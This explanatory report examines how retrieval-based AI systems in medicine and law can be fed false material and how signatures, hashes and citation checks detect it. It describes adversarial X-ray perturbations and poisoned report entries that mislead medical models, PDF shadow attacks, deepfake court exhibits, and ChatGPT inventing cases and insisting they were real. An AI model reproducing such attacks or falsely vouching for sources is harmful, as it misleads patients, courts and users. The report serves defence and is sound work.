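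The attack's success against LLaVA-Med, a small medical model, depended heavily on which encoder the hospital used. When the attack changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, the smallest limit tested, it produced a false pneumonia report for 98% of X-rays with the encoder PMC-CLIP, 48% with BiomedCLIP and 14% with MONET. With a limit of 32 levels, a change that may be visible, the figures were 99%, 93% and 87%.

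The paper's headline figure, an average success rate of over 90%, holds for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med at the largest change, but the average was about 83% in the other three combinations of disease and model. Both models were small and are now old. PMC-CLIP was also so easy to mislead that simpler attacks worked nearly as well on it.

Shang and colleagues tested four ways of cleaning the image before the system reads it, including resizing it at random and reducing the number of brightness levels. The attack still succeeded between 39% and 57% of the time.

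Medusa and M3Att need different defences. Medusa affects one image at a time, and checking for a valid signature from the X-ray machine would expose it. Shang and colleagues suggest that someone might use Medusa to support a false insurance claim. M3Att can mislead the system about a patient whose own X-ray is genuine and correctly signed, so checking the upload would not detect the attack.

### Why a model accepts a doubtful report

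Yang and colleagues argue that models correct blatant errors because they already contain a good deal of medical knowledge. A model combines a retrieved report with that knowledge and with what it can detect in the new image, and the report determines the answer only where the other two leave room for doubt.

As an idealised example, suppose that a retrieved report multiplies the odds of whatever it describes by 10. If the new X-ray clearly shows two healthy lungs, the odds of a collapsed lung may start at 1 to 1,000. A report of a collapsed lung raises them to 1 to 100, and the model still rejects the diagnosis. If the heart's size is borderline, the odds that it is enlarged may start at 1 to 2, and a report of an enlarged heart raises them to 5 to 1.

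The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The team compared M3Att with LIAR, an older attack they adapted for images. On yes/no questions that had retrieved a false entry, GPT-5 Chat scored 97.8 under LIAR and 87.4 under M3Att. But the two attacks also differ in ways besides how obvious their errors are. A cleaner test would give the model the same report with a blatant error and then with a subtle one.

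Other experiments show that models can also accept obvious falsehoods. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one nonexistent laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Physicians checked the cases, and six models answered questions about them, producing 5,400 outputs. The researchers recorded an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

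The average error rate was 66%. Setting the models to give their most predictable answer made no significant difference, and shorter cases produced slightly more errors. General medical knowledge protects poorly against an invented test, possibly because the test contradicts nothing a model has learned. To reject the test, the model would have to treat an unfamiliar name as a warning.

The researchers also added one sentence at the start of the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*. The average error rate fell to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, improved from 53% to 23%.

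That is a large gain for one sentence, but about two thirds of the errors remained. Every case contained an invention, so the experiment also couldn't measure whether the warning made models dismiss real information. A model that dismissed every unfamiliar test would have scored perfectly, but in a hospital it would ignore real, rare tests. Newer models were not necessarily better. Respan, a software vendor, reports that a 2026 follow-up using the same method found an error rate of 65% for GPT-5.

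A warning would probably help less against M3Att, although none of these studies tested that. A warned model can flag an unfamiliar disease name, but a report of a mildly enlarged heart contains nothing comparably unusual to flag.

### Clinical wording as a sign of reliability

Omar's group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital where much of the group works, describes the study's three kinds of material. The researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, collected common health myths from Reddit, and reused the format of 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

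Baydili and colleagues report overall results for 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The models accepted false information in 31.7% of answers to neutrally worded prompts and in 34.6% when the prompt appealed to an authority, such as a senior doctor. The press release mentions only nine models and a million prompts, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives the number of models as 20.

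The kind of document affected the models much more than the appeal to authority did. They accepted false advice far more often in discharge notes than in social media posts, where Science-Based Medicine reports a rate of 9%. The viewpoint article *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls this effect "clinical language shielding", meaning that medical terminology itself makes a text seem credible.

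The difference may be due to the claims' familiarity as well as their wording. Science-Based Medicine describes the social media material as the same false claims in casual language, but the press release describes it as myths that people had already posted on Reddit. If the press release is right, the models' training data probably included debunkings of many of those myths, whereas the false discharge advice was new.

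The researchers found the low rate for social media encouraging, because patients usually write informally. But it is not reassuring for retrieval collections, because nearly everything in them, including M3Att's false reports, is written in the clinical style that models accept most readily.

### An invented disease on the open web

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how far an absurd claim could spread. In early 2024, her team made up bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens, with symptoms of sore, itchy eyes and discoloured lids. They described it in two blog posts and in two papers on a preprint server, which publishes research before peer review.

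The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." Yet in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match the disease. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, but others were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids. Some scientists also cited the papers, evidently without reading them closely.

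Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data reaches a model's answers. At least Copilot may have found the pages through a live web search, since it repeated the claim within months of the first posts. If so, this was a case of poisoned retrieval that required no altered images or knowledge of the system. Anyone who read the papers in full would have seen from the jokes that they were fake, but a retrieval system that passes on only the most relevant passages can omit the acknowledgements.

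### Checking a claim against medical knowledge

Software could have caught bixonimania by looking for the disease in established sources. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a check of this kind by Alber and colleagues, which compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. In their study of poisoned training data, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. They also found that replacing 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while its scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

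Baydili and colleagues describe related systems that search the scientific literature for evidence. One extracts the medical claims from a text, searches the PubMed database for studies of each claim, and assesses whether the claim is true. Another ranks retrieved passages by factual accuracy as well as relevance.

These methods test general claims, such as whether cold milk is a treatment for bleeding, whereas M3Att's reports contain claims about individual patients. The medical literature confirms that hearts can be mildly enlarged, but only evidence about a particular patient can show whether that patient's heart was.

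### Four checks on one false report

Suppose that a hospital wants to check the report of a mildly enlarged heart, which M3Att derived from a report on a normal X-ray. The result depends on how the false report came about:

| Check | Someone altered a signed entry | An outsider added a new entry | The radiologist made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from the day of signing | Does not match | No hash on record | Matches |
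| Hospital's signature | Fails | Missing | Valid |
| Pixel forensics | May notice the altered X-ray | May notice the altered X-ray | Nothing to find |
| Comparison with independent records | Differs from the original report | No matching examination on file | May conflict with other tests |

The hash is useful only if the hospital recorded it before the false entry arrived. A hash first taken afterwards will include the false entry and continue to match. M3Att adds entries instead of altering existing ones, so the sign that an entry may be false is that it has no earlier record. The hospital has to exclude such entries, which it could do by admitting only those with a signed record from intake.

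An X-ray and a report may each have a valid signature even though they don't belong together. Someone could pair a normal X-ray with a genuine report about a different patient, and both files would pass a signature check. A single signature therefore has to cover both files, or both have to carry the same signed examination number.

Pixel forensics can't test the report because it is typed text. The X-ray does contain small changes, and a detector trained to find them might flag it, though Yang and colleagues didn't try this. Detectors for altered scans look mainly for invented tissue, and all the anatomy here is real. A flag also wouldn't show which part of the report was false, and if an attacker left the image unaltered, pixel forensics would have nothing to detect. The team tested false reports attached to unaltered images and found the attack was weaker because the system retrieved those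 entries less often.

The remaining check is to compare the report with independent records. The quickest comparison is with the original report in the hospital's radiology system, which would show that "normal" had become "mild cardiomegaly". The hospital can also look at the patient's other tests, such as an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the heart's size more directly than an X-ray does. A discharge letter that repeats the X-ray report is not an independent source, because it would match the report even if the report were false.

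A second opinion on the X-ray is weaker evidence, because the false report lies within the range where honest doctors differ. If 1% of the reports were false, and a second radiologist disagreed with 80% of the false reports and 10% of the genuine ones, only about one disputed report in 13 would be false. The hospital could use these disagreements to decide which originals to look up first, but deleting every disputed report would remove many genuine ones.

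Looking up the original is harder when a collection comes from outside the hospital. Public datasets such as MIMIC-CXR leave out patients' identities, so a hospital that downloads one can't trace an entry back to a patient's echocardiogram. Removing the names also changes the text, which breaks any signature the radiologist put on the original. The publisher would have to sign the anonymised version, and the hospital could then check each entry in its copy against the publisher's version. This would expose any later change or addition, but not a false report that was in the dataset before the publisher signed it.

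## Signed statutes and invented judgments in legal retrieval

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) signs every PDF on GovInfo, its online repository of federal statutes, regulations and bills. GovInfo also holds millions of opinions from 166 courts, according to the Congressional Data Task Force's *Public Meeting* (2026). A legal AI system that uses GovInfo therefore starts with better evidence of origin than a hospital has for a downloaded set of X-ray reports. However, the signature often gets lost before the text reaches a model, and a genuine opinion can cite a judgment that never existed.

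### What GPO's signature covers

GPO began signing PDFs in early 2008, starting with the president's budget. The signature belongs to the Superintendent of Documents, the GPO official in charge of distributing government publications. Under a policy from GPO (2020), the office also keeps checksums (hashes) of its content and records the chain of custody in each document's metadata.

Courts send their opinions to GPO through a secure transfer, and GPO then signs them, as the Gallagher Law Library (2014) explains. GPO uses no judge's key and attests only that nobody has altered the document since GPO released it, so if a clerk sent the wrong draft, GPO would sign it. A valid signature is direct evidence that GPO published the file and good indirect evidence that the court issued it.

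In its help pages, GPO tells readers to check a file as follows:

1. Open it in Adobe Acrobat or Reader. The PDF viewer in a web browser may not check the signature at all.
2. Look for a blue ribbon, which means that the signature is valid. A yellow warning icon means that someone has changed the file.
3. Open the signature panel and confirm that the signer is the Superintendent of Documents.
4. If the file has changed, use the same panel to open the version that GPO signed.

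Each signed PDF also displays a seal, which is only a picture of an eagle with the words "Authenticated U.S. Government Information". GPO advises readers who want to add comments to print the file to a new PDF, which keeps the eagle but loses the signature. A forger can do the same and then edit the text. A model that looks at the page would find the eagle on both the signed file and the forgery, so the software around it has to check the signature and ignore the seal.

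### What the states require

GPO's policy covers federal material. For state law, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, approved the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act in 2011. More than twenty states have enacted it. The act applies when a state publishes legal material only in electronic form or designates the electronic version as official. It covers the state's constitution, statutes and agency rules, and a state can choose to include court decisions.

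The official publisher must then preserve records securely, keep them permanently available to the public, and give users a way to determine that a record is unaltered. The act doesn't prescribe a technology, so a state can use digital signatures, published hashes or something else.

In return, courts presume that an authenticated record is an accurate copy, and anyone who disputes this has to prove that it isn't. The presumption doesn't cover drafting errors in the statute itself. The act places its duties on the official publisher, so it doesn't require a company that copies a state's code into its own knowledge base to check the copy or pass any proof of authenticity to a model.

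### What reaches a language model

On 22 January 2026, GPO announced a connection that lets language models search GovInfo directly. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools. The model reads a server's list of tools, picks one and sends a request, such as a search for a bill. The server queries the collection and returns the result, and the model writes its answer.

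According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the server gives models basic search and retrieval of current content and metadata, and returns the same response to any model that makes the same request. In July 2026, GPO's *Developer Hub* still listed it as a public preview.

GPO doesn't mention signatures or hashes in either description, or suggest that the server checks signatures or passes them on. If the server returns text, a signature would be of little use to the model, because the signature covers the PDF's bytes. GPO warns that text copied from a signed PDF doesn't carry the signature with it, and the same must be true of a passage that a server sends to a model.

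GPO's manual for GovInfo's older API lists separate links for a document's text, its PDF and its preservation metadata. A program that follows only the text link gets the official wording without proof that it is authentic. The hashes that GPO keeps wouldn't solve this, because a hash of a whole PDF can't verify one paragraph of text.

If a developer has set the model's software to fetch text from GPO's own address over an encrypted link, the connection is good evidence of where the text came from at that moment. That evidence is lost once someone saves the passage in a knowledge base or pastes it into a memo. A firm that needs lasting proof can download the signed PDF, check its signature, extract the text, and store the file's hash and the result of the check with every passage. This would also start a custody record for the collection.

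The server reduces how much a model has to guess. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested models on numerical questions about federal health and spending data. Without help, ChatGPT and Gemini answered 2.1% of the health questions correctly and none of the spending questions. Pilot MCP servers raised accuracy from 18% to 95%. These were 2025 models and the questions weren't legal, but finding the right document is a large part of legal research too.

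According to the same study, a user who sees a link to an official website may trust the answer above it, even if the model misread the data or falsely attributed it to the site. A signature would not remove this risk, and GPO can't prevent it because, as the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* points out, GPO doesn't control how well a model interprets the publications.

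### How someone can add to a signed PDF

A firm that does download the PDFs needs to know that a valid PDF signature guarantees less than most people assume. A PDF is a set of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and pictures, with an index that gives the position of each. To save a change, a program can leave the existing file unchanged and append new objects and a new index. Viewers start from the newest index, so they display the new objects in place of the old ones.

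The signature covers a stated range of bytes, normally the whole file at the time of signing except the gap that holds the signature. If someone later appends an update, the signed bytes don't change, so their hash still matches and the signature still verifies.

The format allows this so that, for example, a second person can sign a contract without breaking the first signature. But the cryptography then proves only that B is intact, so the viewing software has to determine whether U is harmless or changes what the reader sees. Certification, the kind of signature GPO uses, lets the signer forbid all later changes, allow only form filling and signing, or allow comments as well.

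*Shadow Attacks* (2021), by Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann of Ruhr University Bochum, showed that PDF viewers often accepted harmful changes to signed documents. An attacker hides content in a document and, after the victim signs it, appends a small update that reveals the hidden content or covers what the signer saw. The PDF standard permits every part of the update, so a vulnerable viewer still reports the signature as valid. Of the 29 viewers tested, 16 were vulnerable, including Adobe Acrobat. Adobe had released fixes in 2020, after the researchers reported the problem.

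These attacks are a realistic danger with contracts, which one side often drafts and the other signs, but much less so with statutes, because the attacker would need access to the file before GPO signed it. A second study from the same group is closer to GPO's case because it covered attacks on certified PDFs that needed no preparation before signing. In 15 of 26 viewers, an attacker could use comments to change what a certified page appeared to say. That works only if the signer has allowed comments, and GPO apparently hasn't, since it tells readers to print a new copy before commenting.

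Adobe's fixes protect only Adobe's programs. An AI system probably checks PDFs with a different software library, which may lack similar protection. The simplest precaution is to cut the file off where the signed version ends and read only that part. The system could also refuse any GovInfo file with appended content, since GPO's readers have little legitimate reason to add anything.

### When the extracted text differs from the page

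Even in an untouched file, a program and a person may read different things. A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page, and the words that a program extracts don't always match the drawing:

- White letters on a white background, or letters behind a picture, are invisible to a person, but an extraction program returns them.
- A scanned page is a picture. It contains no text unless someone has run character recognition on it, and that may introduce errors.
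- A table inside each font tells software which character every drawn shape represents. If the table is wrong, the page can show a 6 while the program extracts a 4.

The signature covers the drawing instructions, the hidden letters and the font table alike. It is valid whichever version a reader relies on.

Accidents are probably much more common than attacks. Two examples come from the records of *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers cited judgments that ChatGPT had invented. Counsel Stack's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), a free online copy of one of the court's orders, has machine-read text in which the judge's signature has become "ZZ Powe Cae" and the eighth case on a list of eight has the number 9. A PDF copy of the *Mata* court's opinion on sanctions is on the website of the federal court in New Hampshire, and the text layer for its last nine pages contains only the filing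 header. Those pages hold the appendices, including one of the invented judgments, so a program that reads only the text layer misses that judgment.

A system can turn each page into an image, run its own character recognition and compare the result with the extracted text. Small differences will be common, so it makes sense to have a person review only those that affect names, numbers or words such as "not".

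### How Varghese came apart

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the resulting argument on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

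*Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, by the trial judge, Castel (2023), recounts that neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find most of the cases, and that the court ordered LoDuca to supply copies. He filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had looked for Varghese himself and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it said yes and told him he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases.

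The invented opinion had the outward features of a real one. It named three real judges, two of whom do sit on the Eleventh Circuit, and it had a docket number and a reference to the Federal Reporter, the series that publishes federal appeals decisions. Outside records contradicted all this:

- The docket number belonged to an unrelated case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*.
- The page in the Federal Reporter fell within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court.
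- The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

The judgment's text was also incoherent. It started as a wrongful death claim, turned into a dispute about an overbooked flight and stopped without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Today's models can write a coherent judgment, so lawyers should expect fewer clues in the text, though the docket number would still belong to another case.

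Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge the fake opinions had named as an author. Forging a federal judge's signature is a crime, but the fake opinions carried no signature or seal, so he found no violation of that law. The missing signatures hadn't aroused suspicion, presumably because lawyers mostly read opinions as unsigned text in a database. Castel also worried that a future litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

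### The invented case enters the databases

Castel discussed the invented cases by name and attached one of them, Varghese, to his opinion as Appendix A, with a warning not to cite it. This made the fake judgment part of a genuine court document. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian who was watching Westlaw and Lexis that night reports that both databases took in the full text of Varghese and turned its citations into links.

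Within a few days, both had replaced the text of the fake judgment with a picture of it and added a disclaimer. A person can still read the picture, but a text search can't find the words in it. This was a good solution in 2023, but it is weaker for AI systems that read images. Character recognition would turn the picture back into searchable text, and the "do not cite" mark might end up in a different passage from the supposed ruling.

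The invented cases also appeared in documents that didn't warn they were fake. The lawyers Schwartz's firm hired to defend it cited three of them as authorities in their own brief, then noticed and corrected the mistake. In its order of 11 April 2023, the one with the garbled signature, the court listed eight decisions it wanted to see. Six were invented and two were real, but the order doesn't distinguish them because the court was still asking for copies. A retrieval system searching for Varghese could find it in this genuine order, described as one of several "decisions", so a mention in an official document is not evidence that a case exists.

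By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one, a federal appeals court, had cited Varghese. It did so in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), where it disciplined a lawyer and described the danger of invented cases. Neither database links the name Varghese to anything. This shows that the two companies contained the fake within their own products and that courts didn't rely on it, but it doesn't cover the free websites and AI collections that hold their own copies of the opinion.

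### False citations in later decisions

Varghese was the first well-known case of many. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court decisions that report improper AI use in filings, and UNC Law Library compared it with the decisions that carry a warning in each database in early June 2026:

| Source | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's list (US) | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
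| Lexis, with a warning | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw, with a warning | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Lexis and Westlaw come close to Charlotin's number for federal courts, but for state courts Lexis has about 64% as many and Westlaw about 45%. The three use different criteria, and the databases may not hold every state order on Charlotin's list, so the gap doesn't measure how many warnings were missed. Still, a system can't clear a decision just because it has no warning, especially a state decision. All three also leave out false citations that nobody noticed.

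In most of these decisions, the court describes a party's false citation. *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms* (2026) is a subtler example than *Mata* because the lawyer cited a real case and only the quotation was fake.

Courts sometimes make this mistake themselves. In June 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order because the trial court had relied on cases that didn't exist. The following month, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had to withdraw or replace rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, both judges said members of their staff had used AI in drafting the rulings.

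If a repository had signed Neals's opinion on the day it came out, the signature would still be valid despite the false quotations, and it wouldn't show that the judge had withdrawn the opinion. A collection needs a separate, current record of each decision's status.

The 2026 wording of Westlaw's warning attributes the unverified citations to a party or counsel and adds that they "are not attributable to the Court". That fits *Mata*, but it would be wrong for an error like Neals's. Lexis is introducing a more neutral notice, which says that a decision refers to citations that "may be invalid" and that Lexis has not altered them. Lexis also plans to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it.

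Both companies put the warning at the top of the decision. Someone who opens the decision will see it, but a passage retrieved from page 12 won't include a notice from page 1. The system therefore has to attach the warning to every passage, and ideally to the particular citation. Removing all the flagged decisions would be a poor alternative because they include *Mata* itself, the best source for a user who asks whether Varghese is real.

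### What a citation check adds

Unlike a signature check, which tests the document as a whole, a citation check looks up each cited case in an independent collection and compares what it finds with the citation. The comparison is necessary because a fake citation can point to a real page. Varghese's reference, 925 F.3d 1339, means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. That page exists, so a program that tests only whether the reference leads somewhere would approve it. Westlaw and Lexis have both made a similar mistake, occasionally linking a fake case to the real one with the same reference.

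Varghese and the citations inside it fail in different ways, and each requires a further step:

| Citation | What is wrong | Step that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 | Invented case; the page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar* | Compare the names |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 | The name belongs to a 1996 Supreme Court decision, the page to another case | Compare the court, year and reference as well |
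| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* | Real case, but the quotation isn't in it | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| *Begier v. I.R.S.* | Real case, but it doesn't discuss the legal point | Read the decision |

Software can do the first three steps easily and with few errors. The fourth requires judgement, and a language model can help with it but may be wrong. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools built on retrieval hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, but a tool can still find the right case and describe it incorrectly.

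GovInfo is useful for looking up cases, and GPO's guide, *United States Courts Opinions Collection on GovInfo* (2026), explains how to search its court opinions by case name or number. GovInfo has every published volume of the Supreme Court's official reports, with 30,788 cases from 1790 to 2017, according to GPO's *March 2026 Release Notes* (2026). If an old Supreme Court case isn't there, it almost certainly doesn't exist.

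For the lower courts, a failed search is weaker evidence that a case was invented, because the collection goes back only to 2004 and has gaps in the early years. If it held a share c of the real opinions from some court and period, a failed search would raise the odds that the case was invented by a factor of 1/(1 − c), which is 5 at 80% coverage and 100 at 99%. A program should therefore label such a case "not found" and try another database or ask the court's clerk, as happened with Varghese, before anyone calls it fake.

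Courts are starting to require filers to check their citations. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that people filing documents must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. For a knowledge base, the best time to check a decision's citations is when the decision is added. The system can then store the result beside each citation, so that a model retrieving the passage also receives a note if the cited case could not be found.

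A citation check can miss a change to the text of a real decision. Suppose someone takes an appeals decision, changes "affirmed" to "reversed" and uploads it to a law firm's collection. Every case it cites exists, every quotation is accurate, and its own name and docket number are correct. Only a comparison with the signed copy on GovInfo would reveal the change.

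## Disputed exhibits in court: Mendones and draft Rule 901(c)

Most exhibits can't be checked against a copy held by the court, as a judgment can. When one side submits a video, voicemail or screenshot, the judge has to decide whether to admit it, often with little evidence beyond the file and what witnesses say about it.

### The videos of Geri Haas

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in the Superior Court of Alameda County, California. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* reports that the plaintiffs represented themselves. In March 2025, they asked for summary judgment, a decision in their favour without a trial, and filed exhibits in support. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected generative AI had made or altered nine of these exhibits.

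Two of the nine, exhibits 6A and 6C, were videos of a witness named Geri Haas. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, reports that the judge noticed a lack of facial expression and a picture that looped. She could compare the videos with exhibit 36, another recording of Haas that appeared to be genuine. Her findings are reprinted in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence. She found that the accent, rhythm, gestures and expressions were very different from those in exhibit 36. The figures in the suspect videos spoke in a monotone, didn't pause where a speaker normally would, and moved their mouths out of time with the words. Elsewhere in the exhibits, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background from a Ring security camera.

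At a hearing in June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or could not be reached. In July, the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why the case should not end.

Mendones tried to blame Haas for the video, but her explanation depended on Apple Intelligence, the AI features in newer iPhones. The metadata ruled this out, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). It listed the camera for exhibit 6A as an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, whereas Apple Intelligence required iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro. The judge said she was only assuming the metadata was true, since anyone can rewrite unsigned metadata. But false metadata would hardly have helped Mendones, who had filed the video as a genuine recording, so her excuse failed either way. The metadata didn't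 prove that AI had made the video, and the judge relied on the comparison with exhibit 36 to establish that.

The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them. On 9 September 2025, she dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring it again. In early November, she refused to reconsider, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

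Daniel Capra, the law professor who advises the committee as its reporter, calls the *Mendones* deepfake apparently "one of the worst deepfakes ever". The judge also had a real recording of the same witness, which many courts won't have. The case is therefore good evidence that people submit fakes, but not that courts can catch them. Nobody established whether the remaining suspect exhibits were genuine, so an AI system that reads the case file should not treat them as cleared.

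### How little it takes to admit an exhibit

The judge in *Mendones* punished the plaintiffs for deceiving the court. Most disputes raise the narrower question of whether the jury may see the exhibit. Rule 901(a) governs this question in federal courts, and Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* notes that state rules typically have very similar wording. The party offering the exhibit, known as the proponent, needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to conclude that the exhibit is what the proponent claims. The judge doesn't have to believe that the exhibit is genuine, because the jury then decides whether it is.

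One witness can be enough to authenticate a disputed recording. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, the parties disagreed about whether a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The court held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. A good voice clone could pass the same test, since it would also sound right to people who know the speaker.

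"The court admitted exhibit 12" means that a jury could reasonably find the exhibit genuine. A model summarising the court file makes a serious error if it writes "the court found exhibit 12 to be authentic", and a retrieval system could then pass that error on to other cases.

### The two steps of the draft rule

The committee has been discussing deepfakes since 2023 and has a draft of a new Rule 901(c) ready in case it decides that courts need one. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the text. Jesse Furman is a federal judge in Manhattan and chairs the committee. The draft has two steps:

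1. A party that says generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. Otherwise the court doesn't look into the claim.
2. If the challenger does this, the court may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

(Furman's introduction to the draft names the "opponent" as the party with the second burden. That is a slip, because the draft and its official note both put the burden on the proponent.)

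The standards are easier to compare using p, the probability that an item is authentic. Rule 901(a) is met if a reasonable juror could put p above 0.5. The first step of the draft is met if a reasonable person could put p below 0.5. The same recording can meet both tests, because reasonable people can disagree. The draft's second step then requires the judge's own estimate of p to be above 0.5. A judge who puts p at 0.3 might have to admit the recording today, but would have to exclude it under the draft.

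National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* argues for keeping the existing rules, but it gives a useful example. A woman receives threatening voicemails from a former partner and emails recordings of them to the police. Her call log shows a blocked number, and she no longer has the phone. The man denies making the calls and says the recordings are deepfakes.

If she recognises his voice, the recordings will probably satisfy Rule 901(a). Under the draft, he could not start an inquiry just by saying "deepfake". It is less clear whether a sworn denial would be enough, since a reasonable person might believe it. Judges seem likely to differ. In a survey described below, of 679 federal judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, about 42% said they would first want minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% a reasoned argument, and only 3% expert evidence.

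According to the draft's official note, if the man passed the first step, the woman's recognition of his voice would ordinarily no longer be enough, because a person who knows the voice may be fooled. A hash of her email attachments would add little, since it could show only that nobody had changed the recordings after she sent them. The phone company's records would be better evidence if they showed that he had called her at the right times and for the length of each message.

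Her missing phone is a greater loss than the missing original of one file. In an article that Capra reprints, the forensic examiner Lars Daniel explains that he prefers to examine the device because it also holds neighbouring files, system logs and the record of which program created what. If a threatening message exists only as a screenshot, with no matching entry in the phone's message database or backups, someone probably made it up. The phone is therefore a rough custody record that nobody had to plan. Daniel concedes that examining the phone won't catch every fake, because someone can use the phone to photograph a monitor.

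The draft covers only generative AI. Capra argues that a wider rule would expose harmless tools, such as sharpening filters, to challenge, and that standard detection tools find older kinds of fakes more easily. The second reason is doubtful for documents. The laboratory report in which someone changed a 6 to a 4 with an ordinary PDF editor would still only have to meet the low threshold of Rule 901(a), and it might contain nothing for a detector to find. The person challenging a forgery also often can't tell which program made it. The committee has asked for advice on whether the rule should cover all AI, but that still wouldn't cover the PDF editor.

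### A detector's score without an expert

Suppose the man runs the voicemails through a detector, which reports an 86% likelihood that they are fake, and his lawyer wants to show the jury the printout. The committee's other draft, Rule 707, would cover this. It applies to the output of an AI system that a party presents at trial without an expert, if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. The proponent must establish that the output:

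- will help the jury or judge
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The proponent would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The other side would also be entitled to notice.

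Under the draft's official note, judges are to consider whether the system's makers or others have validated it in circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone independent has evaluated it, and whether the result can be reproduced. A single detector printout would almost certainly fail on these criteria. Showing that the detector works well on clean files wouldn't be enough either, because detectors can lose most of their accuracy after compression, and these recordings have been through a voicemail system and an email.

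The number can also mislead. If one recording in 100 were fake, only about 15% of the flags from a detector as good as the one in the laboratory example would be correct. If other evidence had already raised the probability of a fake to one in four, the same flag would raise it to about 86%. Unless the detector's score takes that other evidence into account, it will be the same in both cases, so "86%" on the screen is not the probability that the man is telling the truth.

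A judge deciding whether to admit the voicemails could still look at the printout, because under Rule 104(a) the only evidence rules that bind judges on preliminary questions are those on privilege. A score too weak for the jury might therefore help the man pass the first step of Rule 901(c). This is reasonable if the judge treats the score as a reason to ask for phone records, but risky if the score becomes the reason for excluding a genuine threat.

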